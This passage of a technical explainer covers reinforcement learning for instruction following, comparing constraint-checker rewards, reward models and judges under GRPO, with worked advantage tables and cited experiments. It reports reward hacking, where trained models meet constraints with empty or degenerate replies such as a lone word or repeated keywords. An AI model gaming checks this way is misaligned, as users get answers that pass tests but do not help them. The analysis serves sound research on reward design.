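# Combining constraint-checker rewards with response-quality signals in reinforcement learning

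## Constraint checkers, quality scores and the training loop that uses them

People often attach conditions to their requests to language models, such as a summary in under 300 words, a product description that mentions the brand twice, or an answer without bullet points. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to meet these conditions. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. A word limit suits this method well because a few lines of code can check it on millions of responses with very little compute. But this check doesn't measure the quality of the response, and a model trained on it alone tends to meet the limit but answer poorly. Developers therefore add a second score for how well the response answers the prompt. They can combine the two scores in several ways,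 which train the model toward different behavior.

### Request and constraint

The method splits a prompt into a request and one or more constraints. The *request* is the task the user wants done, apart from any conditions on the form of the answer. A *constraint* is a condition the response must meet, such as a length, a format or a required word. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) build training prompts by taking a prompt from a public dataset and appending up to six constraints. They use a list of known conflicts to avoid combining constraints that contradict each other.

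Prompts in IFEval, the most common benchmark for this skill, have the same structure. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a page in the UK government's collection of model evaluations, gives an example in which the model must summarize the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must be at least 300 words long, contain no commas and highlight at least three titled sections. Each of these three constraints has its own checker.

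A *constraint checker* is a program that returns 1 if a response meets a constraint and 0 if it does not. For example, a shorter IFEval prompt, from a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, is a request for the name of the green-eyed monster that makes people jealous, with the constraint "less than 3 sentences". The dataset stores the prompt with the name and settings of its checker, which counts the sentences in the response and compares the total with the limit. "Jealousy." and "It is a monster. It is green." both pass, although the second does not name the monster. A correct one-sentence answer followed by two sentences on Shakespeare fails because it is three sentences long.

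Google Research's *instructions test*, the file of tests for IFEval's checkers, shows that a response can pass a check without meaningful content. One test gives the sentence checker the string `xxxx. xx,x! xxxx. x(x)x?`, which has four sentence endings and no words. The limit is fewer than five sentences, so the string should pass. The checking function takes only the response as input and has no access to the request.

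*Constraint satisfaction* is the share of checks that a model's responses pass. Inspect Evals measures it over single constraints or over whole prompts, where a prompt passes only if the response meets every constraint, and either measure can use strict or loose checking. Loose checking tests eight versions of the response, with the first line, the last line and the markdown asterisks removed in every combination, and one passing version is enough. A response that opens with a line such as "Sure, here it is" can therefore still pass a check on its first word.

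When a prompt has several constraints, training requires a similar choice about whether to reward partial compliance. Pyatkin and colleagues add up the rewards for each constraint met, so a response that meets only some of them still earns some reward. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 only if the response meets every constraint that code can check.

Some constraints compete with the request. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary is unlikely to take that form, so a model has to trade the quality of the summary against following the constraint. A few of their training constraints override the request entirely by requiring the model to repeat the prompt word for word without answering it. A score for answer quality is misleading there, since the right response contains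 no answer. Most constraints are milder. A three-sentence limit, for example, leaves enough room to explain most things decently, so it is rarely the reason for a poor explanation.

### Two ways to score the answer

A *quality signal* is any score for how well a response answers the request. It usually comes from a reward model or a judge.

A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It learns from pairs: for a prompt $x$, people or an AI system have compared two responses and preferred one, $y^{+}$, to the other, $y^{-}$. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

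$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the network gives the preferred response 7.4 and the other 5.1, the difference of 2.3 corresponds to a 91% probability that the preferred response wins the comparison, so the loss is small. Scores of 107.4 and 105.1 would produce the same loss. The formula uses only differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so the raw scores have no natural zero, and a 7 means little unless we know how the same network scores other responses. Pyatkin and colleagues needed a cutoff between good and bad answers, and they chose 7 because it was roughly their reward model's average score over a large set of examples.

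A *judge* is a language model prompted to score a response or answer yes-or-no questions about it. Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge to measure *response quality* after training. They prompted it to give a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity as criteria. They first removed the constraint from the user's prompt so that the score would reflect how well the response met the rest of the request. But the judge's instructions still mention how well the response conforms to the constraints, which leaves some doubt about what the scores measured.

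A judge needs no preference data of its own, and developers can change its criteria by editing a paragraph of text. It also scores responses on a scale with a defined minimum and maximum. The drawback is the computing time it needs. Peng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as a judge on eight H800 GPUs. Scoring one batch of 32 prompts with 16 responses each took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the time for a training step.

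The same team used the judge only for soft constraints such as style, rather than to mark the whole answer. The judge returns a 1 or a 0 on these, and code checks the hard constraints (length, format, keywords). They support this division with a benchmark where the verifier must pick the better of two responses. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke only soft ones, code picked correctly 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Figures below 50% on a two-way choice probably mean that many pairs received equal verdicts. The judge did especially badly on keywords and length, which involve counting, so there is good reason to leave those to code. But a response can pass a style constraint and still leave the question unanswered.

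### One step of GRPO

The model being trained is called the *policy*, and an algorithm turns the scores into changes in its weights. Both teams use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 method that is also the baseline in *MDP-GRPO* (2026) for prompts with several constraints.

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, with some randomness so that they differ. Pyatkin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both set $G$ to 16 in their main runs. The checker, reward model or judge then scores every response, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*:

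$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage means a response is better than the policy's usual attempt at this prompt, and a negative one means it is worse. An earlier algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a separate network to estimate the reward of the usual attempt. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the responses it has just sampled. Implementations differ slightly. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) divides by $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which is also the convention used for the numbers below. Both it and *MDP-GRPO* add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards are equal.

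The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) writes the quantity that the policy maximises as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

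The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated policy $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping limits how much a single batch can change the policy. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad one once its probability has fallen by 20%. The last term penalizes distance from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Some runs omit the penalty. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 when they started from base models, which have had no training as chat assistants.

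The advantage depends only on differences in reward within the group. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update, however bad the responses were. A checker for a single constraint easily produces such ties because it returns only two values. Once the policy complies every time on a prompt, the checker's reward stops changing the policy there, so it doesn't make empty answers any less likely than good ones.

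Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. So when a reward model's score is the only reward, it doesn't matter that the score has no meaningful zero. The zero point matters when a formula multiplies the score by the checker's result or compares the score with a fixed cutoff. The scale of the score matters when a formula adds it to the checker's result.

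### Four responses to one prompt

A small example shows what each score does by itself. The prompt is "Explain why leaves change colour, in exactly three sentences." (IFEval's sentence checker can test this with two checks, at least three sentences and fewer than four.) Let $V$ be the checker's result and $S$ a quality score between 0 and 1, such as a judge's mark rescaled to that range. $S$ measures only how well the response explains the colours, regardless of how many sentences it uses. The policy has written a group of four responses.

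Response A reads: "Leaves look green in summer because they are full of chlorophyll. In autumn the tree breaks the chlorophyll down and stops replacing it. The yellow and orange pigments that were there all along then show through." Response B reads: "Leaves are a part of nature. Their colour can change. Many people enjoy seeing this." Response C gives the same explanation as A but also covers the red pigments that some trees make in autumn, and is five sentences long. Response D is six sentences about raking the lawn, with a passing mention of cold weather.

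Under $V$ alone, the group's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. Under $S$ alone, the mean is 0.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.334.

| Response | V | S | Advantage under V alone | Advantage under S alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complies, answers well | 1 | 0.7 | +1.00 | +0.67 |
| B: complies, says nothing | 1 | 0.1 | +1.00 | −1.12 |
| C: five sentences, answers well | 0 | 0.9 | −1.00 | +1.27 |
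| D: does neither | 0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −0.82 |

With the checker as the only reward, GRPO reinforces A and B equally, and it penalizes the best explanation in the group, which fails the check, as much as the worst failure. Any pass-or-fail reward has this effect. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, all correct responses share one advantage and all incorrect responses another, so the objective doesn't depend on how the policy divides its probability among the responses that pass. B is a case of *literal compliance*, meaning that it meets the wording of the constraint but fails to answer the request. It may also be the safer response, because a real explanation is more likely to run into a fourth sentence than three empty remarks are. Pyatkin and colleagues did find lower judge scores after *checker-only training* (reinforcement learning on constraint checkers with no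 quality signal, which the literature calls IF-RLVR).

When the quality score is the only reward, B gets the lowest advantage of the four, as it should. But C now gets the highest, nearly twice A's, because its extra sentences made the explanation fuller and weren't penalized. A policy trained this way would learn to explain leaves well and ignore the limit.

Response B passes the checker but has a low quality score, while C fails the checker but has an acceptable quality score. GRPO uses only one reward per response, so $V$ and $S$ need to be combined in a way that reinforces A but not B or C.

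## What models learn when only the checker is rewarded

When the checker's result is the only reward, GRPO treats a real explanation and three empty sentences the same if both pass the check. Several teams have measured the effect on trained models and found that compliance rises, but their experiments differ in how clearly they show that the checker reward makes answers worse.

### More compliance, weaker answers

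Pyatkin and colleagues ran their main experiment on Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It had already learned from example conversations and then from pairs of better and worse responses, through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. The team took requests from Tülu 3's own training data and appended constraints from two lists, the 25 types in IFEval and 29 new types written for training. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is

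$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the checker's result for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight. If both equal 1, a response that meets four of five constraints earns 4 points.

The team built IFBench to test whether the skill carries over to new constraints. It has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that don't occur in training. Most of the constraints are appended to requests from real chatbot conversations. The scores before and after training were as follows.

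| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraint types used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | New constraint types | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Answers to ordinary requests, compared by a judge | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning puzzles | 68.7 | 68.9 |

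The model did learn something general about constraints. Its score on IFBench's word-level constraints, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, rose from 7.0 to 48.1. It also kept nearly all of its performance on the last three benchmarks, which test mathematics, knowledge and reasoning with questions that have one right answer.

The exception is AlpacaEval 2, where the score fell by more than a third. In this benchmark, a judge compares the model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The requests have no appended constraints, so the model also got worse at ordinary conversation. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause such a loss. The released Tülu 3 8B went through a different reinforcement learning stage after DPO and scores 34.5 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above its score before that stage. But that stage raised its IFEval score only to 82.4, so the released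 model may have kept its chat quality partly because it learned much less about constraints.

Developers could use the checkers to pick out good and bad examples instead of using reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this with the same prompts and starting model they used for GRPO, training with DPO on pairs in which one response met every constraint and the other missed at least one. The DPO model scored 79.7 on IFEval, against 89.7 for the GRPO model. The difference on IFBench was much smaller, 29.3 against 30.6.

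In one output, a model over-optimized for the checker reward responded to a math problem by repeating five keywords in bold. In the problem, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan it cuts from the price. The task is to find the price cut that maximizes the daily profit. The appended constraints require at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and at least six highlighted sections. Repeating the bolded keywords can meet all of these constraints because each repetition adds to the word count, the number of times "interview" appears and the number of highlighted sections.

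The response could have met the constraints and still solved the problem, because the solution takes only a few lines of algebra (a cut of 19.60 yuan gives a daily profit of 10,404 yuan) and 972 words leave plenty of space for it. A response with the algebra and some awkwardly placed keywords would have earned the same reward, but it would have been harder to produce. A single example doesn't show how common such outputs are, which is why *IFDECORATOR* (2025) proposes trap instructions that detect them.

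Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar loss across whole benchmarks when they used GPT-4.1 to rate responses. On both IFEval and IFBench, GPT-4.1 rated the responses from before training higher, although those from after training passed more checks. To address this, they added a reward model's score to the checker's reward.

In a comparison of four existing models, higher compliance didn't always come with lower quality. Tülu 3 70B had the most positive correlation between passing the check and getting a good rating from the judge, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had the most negative one.

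Other evidence is more favorable to checker-only training. In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four models from the Qwen and Llama families only on constraints that code can check. All four scored higher afterward on FollowBench and CFBench, two benchmarks that include soft constraints such as style. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, rose from 61.4 to 69.0 on FollowBench and from 44 to 49 on CFBench. The team also measured attention weights, which describe how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. After checker-only training, the model put more weight on the request and less on the constraint, which suggests that it had not learned to ignore the request.

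However, these benchmarks measure whether a response meets its constraints, and a response can meet them without being a good answer. Attention weights don't measure answer quality either. The gains also depend on the setup, since another team's later checker-only runs lowered FollowBench scores for several models.

Zeng and colleagues credit their results to the accuracy of code-based checks, which reached 96% precision against human labels. But accurate constraint checks don't help with anything the reward leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found something similar on medical and scientific questions, where even strong verifiers didn't prevent reward hacking if the rubric omitted important kinds of failure.

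### Frontier models on IFBench

Much larger models show the same split between compliance and quality. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave IFBench prompts to frontier models. They measured constraint satisfaction with the loose version of IFBench's checkers. They measured response quality by averaging 1-to-10 ratings from three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality.

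To test whether the more compliant models were just worse at answering, the team also gave the models the requests without their constraints, and all the models got high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

DeepSeek V4 Pro provides the clearest example. Given only the request, it wrote a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33 on average. When the team added a constraint to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and its rating dropped to 2.00. The checker passes this response because it contains five numbers, but a full explanation with five numbers would also have passed.

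This reply counts as a complete success on a benchmark that reports only constraint satisfaction. That affects how people compare models, because the evaluation company Artificial Analysis bases its instruction-following assessment on IFBench's compliance scores alone, as Yoon and colleagues point out. A developer who wants to do well on that assessment has little reason to fix such replies.

Yoon and colleagues observe high compliance and low quality in models whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following, citing the reports on DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Checker rewards may not explain the whole pattern, because frontier models also differ in size, data and every other part of their training. Comparing finished models can't separate these influences, so measuring one model before and after reinforcement learning gives better evidence.

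### OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of these checkpoints, each with one from after DPO and one from after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the checkpoint from after reinforcement learning satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but answered the requests less well.

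The two checkpoints in each pair share the same training history up to the end of DPO, so the reinforcement learning stage must account for the difference. It is less clear which part of that stage was responsible. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the stage mixed constraint prompts with mathematics, coding and general chat. Constraint prompts made up 29% of the data for the Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and 22% for the Instruct models, which answer directly.

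A response to a constraint prompt earned 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise, while a judge, Qwen3 32B, scored responses to chat prompts between 0 and 1. The training therefore included a quality signal, but never on constraint prompts. The developers left out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The developers' own test results make it harder to blame only the constraint prompts. Each cell below gives the score after DPO, then the score after reinforcement learning.

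| Model | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

The models that gained the most on IFBench did not lose the most on AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that learning to comply was not what damaged the chat answers. The 7B Think model had the largest gain on IFBench, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose slightly, by little more than the benchmark's usual variation between runs. The 32B Instruct model gained only 3.4 points on IFBench but lost almost 10 on AlpacaEval 2. Some of that loss probably came from another part of the training, such as mathematics, where this model improved greatly.

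Results from longer training are consistent with a trade-off between constraint following and response quality. The developers extended the 32B Think run from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1. Its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. But the extra steps used the same mixture of tasks, so these changes don't isolate the effect of training on constraints.

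A separate experiment in *Olmo 3* comes closer. The developers trained a 7B Think model on constraint prompts alone, and its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose, the same trade-off that Pyatkin and colleagues found in Tülu 3. A second run on the full mixture reached a similar IFEval score and kept AlpacaEval high. The developers attribute this to the judge's reward on chat prompts, which is plausible, but the second run also added mathematics and code, and either could have helped.

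The mixture protected the AlpacaEval score in that run, but Yoon and colleagues still found worse answers on IFBench. The two benchmarks may measure different habits. AlpacaEval resembles the chat prompts, where a judge scored the answers, while IFBench resembles the constraint prompts, where only the checker did. A model could learn from such a mixture to answer fully when a prompt has no constraint and to do the minimum when it has one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, quality scores on separate chat prompts won't fix the answers to constrained prompts.

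### The term that the checker leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what is missing from the reward. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraint and $y$ a response. A good response is one that is likely given both the request and the constraint, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid y, x)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so it has no influence on which response is best. Taking logarithms of the rest, the best response is the one that maximizes

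$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term measures how well the response fits the constraint. The second measures how likely the response would be if the request had no constraint. A checker's reward stands in for the first term, but checker-only training has no substitute for the second.

The omission matters a lot when code can check the constraint. A response then either meets the constraint or doesn't, so $p(c \mid y, x)$ is 1 or 0 and its logarithm is 0 or minus infinity. The first term therefore rules out every response that fails and scores all the passing responses equally, so only the second term can be used to rank them.

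The earlier prompt about autumn leaves can illustrate this with invented probabilities. Suppose a model asked only to explain why leaves change colour gives a five-sentence explanation 60% of the time, a three-sentence explanation 2% of the time and three empty sentences 0.01% of the time. A three-sentence limit rules out the five-sentence explanation but doesn't change the ratio between responses that meet it, so by Bayes' rule the short explanation should be 200 times as likely as the empty sentences. But the checker gives both a reward of 1. If the policy keeps to the limit more reliably when it writes empty sentences, training can erase or even reverse the original preference for the explanation.

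The second term can be estimated with a language model. For the OLMo 3 pairs, Yoon and colleagues computed how likely the DPO checkpoint was to write each of the two checkpoints' responses, given only the request. The responses from after reinforcement learning were less likely and also lower in quality. This result fits the diagnosis, but likelihood is not a measure of quality. Repetitive text can be very likely and have little content, so rewarding likelihood alone can encourage empty repetition.

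GRPO already includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which should discourage empty sentences if the reference policy rarely writes them. However, the penalty compares the two policies on the whole prompt, including the constraint, and applies to every change in behavior, so it also discourages the model from learning to comply.

Yoon and colleagues tried several penalty strengths in checker-only training of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. At the strongest setting, response quality stayed at its original 3.98 out of 10, largely because the model learned almost nothing, with constraint satisfaction rising only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

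### When the constraint itself rules out a good answer

A lower quality rating doesn't prove that a model is hacking its reward, because some constraints leave no room for a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. Such a recipe can hardly explain both when to whip the mascarpone and when to spread it if it can name mascarpone only once. Many models write a decent recipe and break the rule, while models trained with a checker tend to follow the rule and write a worse recipe. If the user meant the rule seriously, following it may be the right choice, but a judge that sees only the request will still give the response a lower rating.

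IFBench also contains constraints that override the request, such as "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests". Pyatkin and colleagues checked the benchmark by hand to avoid prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint, but their published list still includes three constraint types that require copying.

A rough calculation suggests these three can't explain much of the drop in ratings. Suppose all 58 types are equally common, and training takes a model from never obeying the copying constraints to always obeying them. If its rating on those prompts drops from 4.5 to 1, its average over the benchmark falls by less than 0.2 points. In Yoon and colleagues' checker-only runs, the average fell by more than 1.5 points from a start of about 4.5. However, the calculation doesn't cover milder conflicts, such as the alphabet rule mentioned earlier,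 which are much more common.

The best answer to the objection comes from prompts on which the model already complied. Yoon and colleagues looked at cases where the model's response passed the checker both before and after checker-only training, and found that quality fell there too, by 1.26 points on average. The constraint can't explain this loss, because the model's earlier responses to the same prompts also met it and were better on average.

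In one such case, the user asks what a piece of Python code does, and the response may not repeat any word more than five times. Before training, the model explained the code in three sentences, which passed the check and got a 7 out of 10 from the judge. After training, the model's entire response was the word "config", which also passed but got a 1.

Training may change a response that already passes because, as in the autumn leaves example, a response with less content is less likely to fail the checker. Some of the model's explanations will use "the" or "function" too often and fail, while a one-word response can never break the limit on repeating words. The model could also carry over habits learned from harder constraints to prompts that don't need them.

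Quality fell further, by 2.05 points, on prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. Part of the difference may be unavoidable when a constraint is difficult to meet. But some of the newly passing responses also got worse in ways the constraint didn't require. One user wanted definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined all four but omitted the markers, while the trained model used the markers but omitted the definitions, although it could have included both.

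## Weighted sums and what normalization does to the weights

The simplest way to combine the checker's result $V$ with the quality score $S$ is to add them, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$R = wV + (1 - w)S$$

The table compares weights of 0.5 and 0.3 on the four responses to the autumn leaves prompt. A weight of 0.5 looks like an even split between compliance and quality.

| Response | V | S | Reward at w = 0.5 | Advantage | Reward at w = 0.3 | Advantage |
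|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complies, answers well | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | +1.35 | 0.79 | +1.24 |
| B: complies, says nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | +0.23 | 0.37 | −0.45 |
| C: five sentences, answers well | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.14 | 0.63 | +0.59 |
| D: does neither | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −1.45 | 0.14 | −1.38 |

A ranks first at both weights, but not under either score alone. At a weight of 0.5, however, the empty response B scores higher than the good explanation C and gets a positive advantage, so training makes empty responses more likely. At 0.3, C scores higher than B, so the policy learns to avoid empty responses, but it also learns that a good explanation may run over the limit.

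No other weight fixes this. B's advantage is negative only when $w$ is below 0.43, and C's only when $w$ is above 0.46. Between those values GRPO reinforces both of them. The problem is that in a weighted sum, passing the check is always worth $w/(1-w)$ points of quality. C is 0.8 points better than B, so it gets the higher reward whenever passing is worth less than that. At a weight of 0.5, passing is worth a full point, which is the whole range of $S$, so a response that fails the check can't outrank even the worst response that passes.

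The sum does repair one fault of checker-only training. If every response in a group passes, $V$ is the same for all of them and cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, so only $S$ ranks the responses. The weight cancels too, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that contains the same factor $1-w$. Even at $w = 0.99$, training would favor the better explanations as strongly as if $S$ were the only reward. This matters because Yoon and colleagues found that checker-only training made answers worse even on prompts where the model already complied. But $V$ and the weight also cancel when every response in a group fails, so GRPO then reinforces the failing response with the highest $S$ at any weight below 1.

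These numbers assume that $S$ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a reward model scores the four responses 7, 1, 9 and 2, and a developer adds the checker's 0 or 1 to each score. The totals are 8, 2, 9 and 2. C comes first, with an advantage of +1.15 against A's +0.84, and B only ties with D despite complying. Adding the raw numbers is equivalent to giving the checker a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09. If the reward model's scores differed by only a few hundredths, the checker would dominate the total.

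### Sums in published training rewards

An early published sum covers more than constraints. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, start from a reward model's score $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ and add the results of separate checks $a_i$:

$$r(x, y) = \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x, y)$$

A language model reads the prompt and selects the set of checks to run, $A_x$. One check looks for factual differences between two responses and tests them against a search engine or a model's own knowledge. The other extracts the length, format and keyword constraints from the prompt, writes a program to test each one, and returns the fraction that the response meets. The reward model is ArmoRM, which was trained on human preferences. $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ are set to 1.0. Equal weights don't give the parts equal influence, because the influence of ArmoRM's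 score depends on how much it varies between responses to the same prompt.

Still, the sum picks better responses than ArmoRM alone. The team built a test of 444 response pairs in which one response meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one. (They call it IFBench, but it is not the IFBench by Pyatkin and colleagues.) On pairs where the worse response broke a single constraint, accuracy was 59.5% for ArmoRM and 78.0% for the version of the sum that used GPT-4o mini for the checks. Replacing the constraint programs with a plain score from GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy over the whole test from 75.5% to 60.4%, so the programs account for most of the gain.

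Peng and colleagues didn't use this reward in online reinforcement learning, because of the cost. They sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the best and worst of each eight. Training on pairs chosen by the sum gave an IFEval score of 58.2, against 52.7 for pairs chosen by ArmoRM. Scores on MT-Bench, where a judge rates conversations, were about level at 6.1 and 6.0. DPO on such pairs uses only which response scored highest and which lowest. The experiment therefore supports the sum's ranking of responses, but it can't show how the sizes of the score differences would affect training with GRPO.

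The same team's later method, VERIF, does use GRPO. Its reward is the average of two 0-or-1 scores, one from code that checks the hard constraints and one from a judge that checks the soft ones. The judge checks only what the constraints mention, so even its half of the reward measures compliance rather than general quality.

The ablation fits that reading. Peng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 SFT, the version of Tülu 3 from before DPO, with parts of the reward removed. Removing the judge lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7 and the score on CFBench, which includes many soft constraints, from 72 to 59. About 78% of the constraints in the training data are soft, so checking with code alone leaves most of them unrewarded. Having the judge check all constraints, including the hard ones, lowered each score by less than 3 points.

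The effect on ordinary chat is harder to interpret. With the full reward, Tülu 3 SFT's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. Rewarding content and style may well teach a weak chat model to answer better. But Tülu 3 SFT started so low that its gain is little evidence of whether the reward would preserve the chat quality of a model that already answers well, as Tülu 3 8B DPO did before checker-only training.

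Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, score quality directly and in two ways. Before training, GPT-5 reads each prompt and writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that prompt. During training a judge answers yes, partly or no on each criterion, which gives the rubric score $s_r$. The judge also gives the whole response a mark out of ten, which the team divides by ten to get the overall score $s_g$. A third score, $s_c$, is the share of constraint checkers that the response passes. The reward is

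$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + a\, s_g}{2 + a}$$

If a prompt has no constraint that code can check, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1 + a$. The team divides the overall mark by ten so that its larger scale doesn't let it dominate.

The weight $a$ starts at 1 and falls linearly to 0 over 800 training steps. Early on, sampled responses differ a lot in overall quality, and a single score can distinguish them. Later the responses become more alike, and the team expects the specific criteria to be more informative. They didn't compare this schedule with a constant weight.

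The schedule also makes compliance more valuable over time, because the checkers' share of the reward rises from a third to a half. Suppose that the rubric score and the overall score on the leaves prompt both equal $S$. The reward is then the simple sum with $w = 1/(2+a)$, and C outranks B for the first 600 steps but falls below it for the last 200. A real rubric might also include the three-sentence limit among its criteria, which would increase the penalty for breaking it from the start of training.

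### What the checkers add to a quality signal

Weng and colleagues tested the parts of this reward separately on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, keeping the prompts, settings and training budget the same. They also ran a version that used only Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model. WritingBench uses a judge to score writing tasks.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
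| Skywork reward model only | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The reward model improved the policy's writing but not its IFEval score, much as the quality score alone would favor C in the leaves example. Adding code checks to the two judge scores raised IFEval by 3.5 points and the average over IFEval, IFBench and WritingBench from 47.8 to 49.9. At these weights, the checkers improved compliance without lowering the writing score.

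There is no run with only the code checks, since many of the training prompts have no constraint that code can test. The ablation therefore measures the effect of adding checkers to a quality signal, while the problem described so far concerned adding a quality signal to checkers. The full reward's results on other models give indirect evidence about that problem. The reward raised IFBench scores by 3.4 to 7.9 points for all four models the team trained, and all four also improved on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to difficult user requests. By contrast, Pyatkin and colleagues saw AlpacaEval scores fall after checker-only training. But Arena-Hard and WritingBench don't measure how well a model answers when it also has to satisfy an IFBench constraint, which is where Yoon and colleagues found the worst damage.

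Code checks also make the reward less noisy. The team took 100 prompts with 16 responses each and scored the same responses ten times, with and without the checks. The highest-ranked response met every constraint in 48.0% of scorings without the checks and 69.5% with them. The checks also reduced how often a response's advantage changed sign between scorings, from 18.6% to 11.8%. When the sign changes, training would reinforce a response under one scoring and penalize it under another, only because the judge gave a slightly different answer.

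### Stated and effective weights

Putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't ensure that a weight of 0.5 gives them equal influence. The advantage of response $i$ under a weighted sum is

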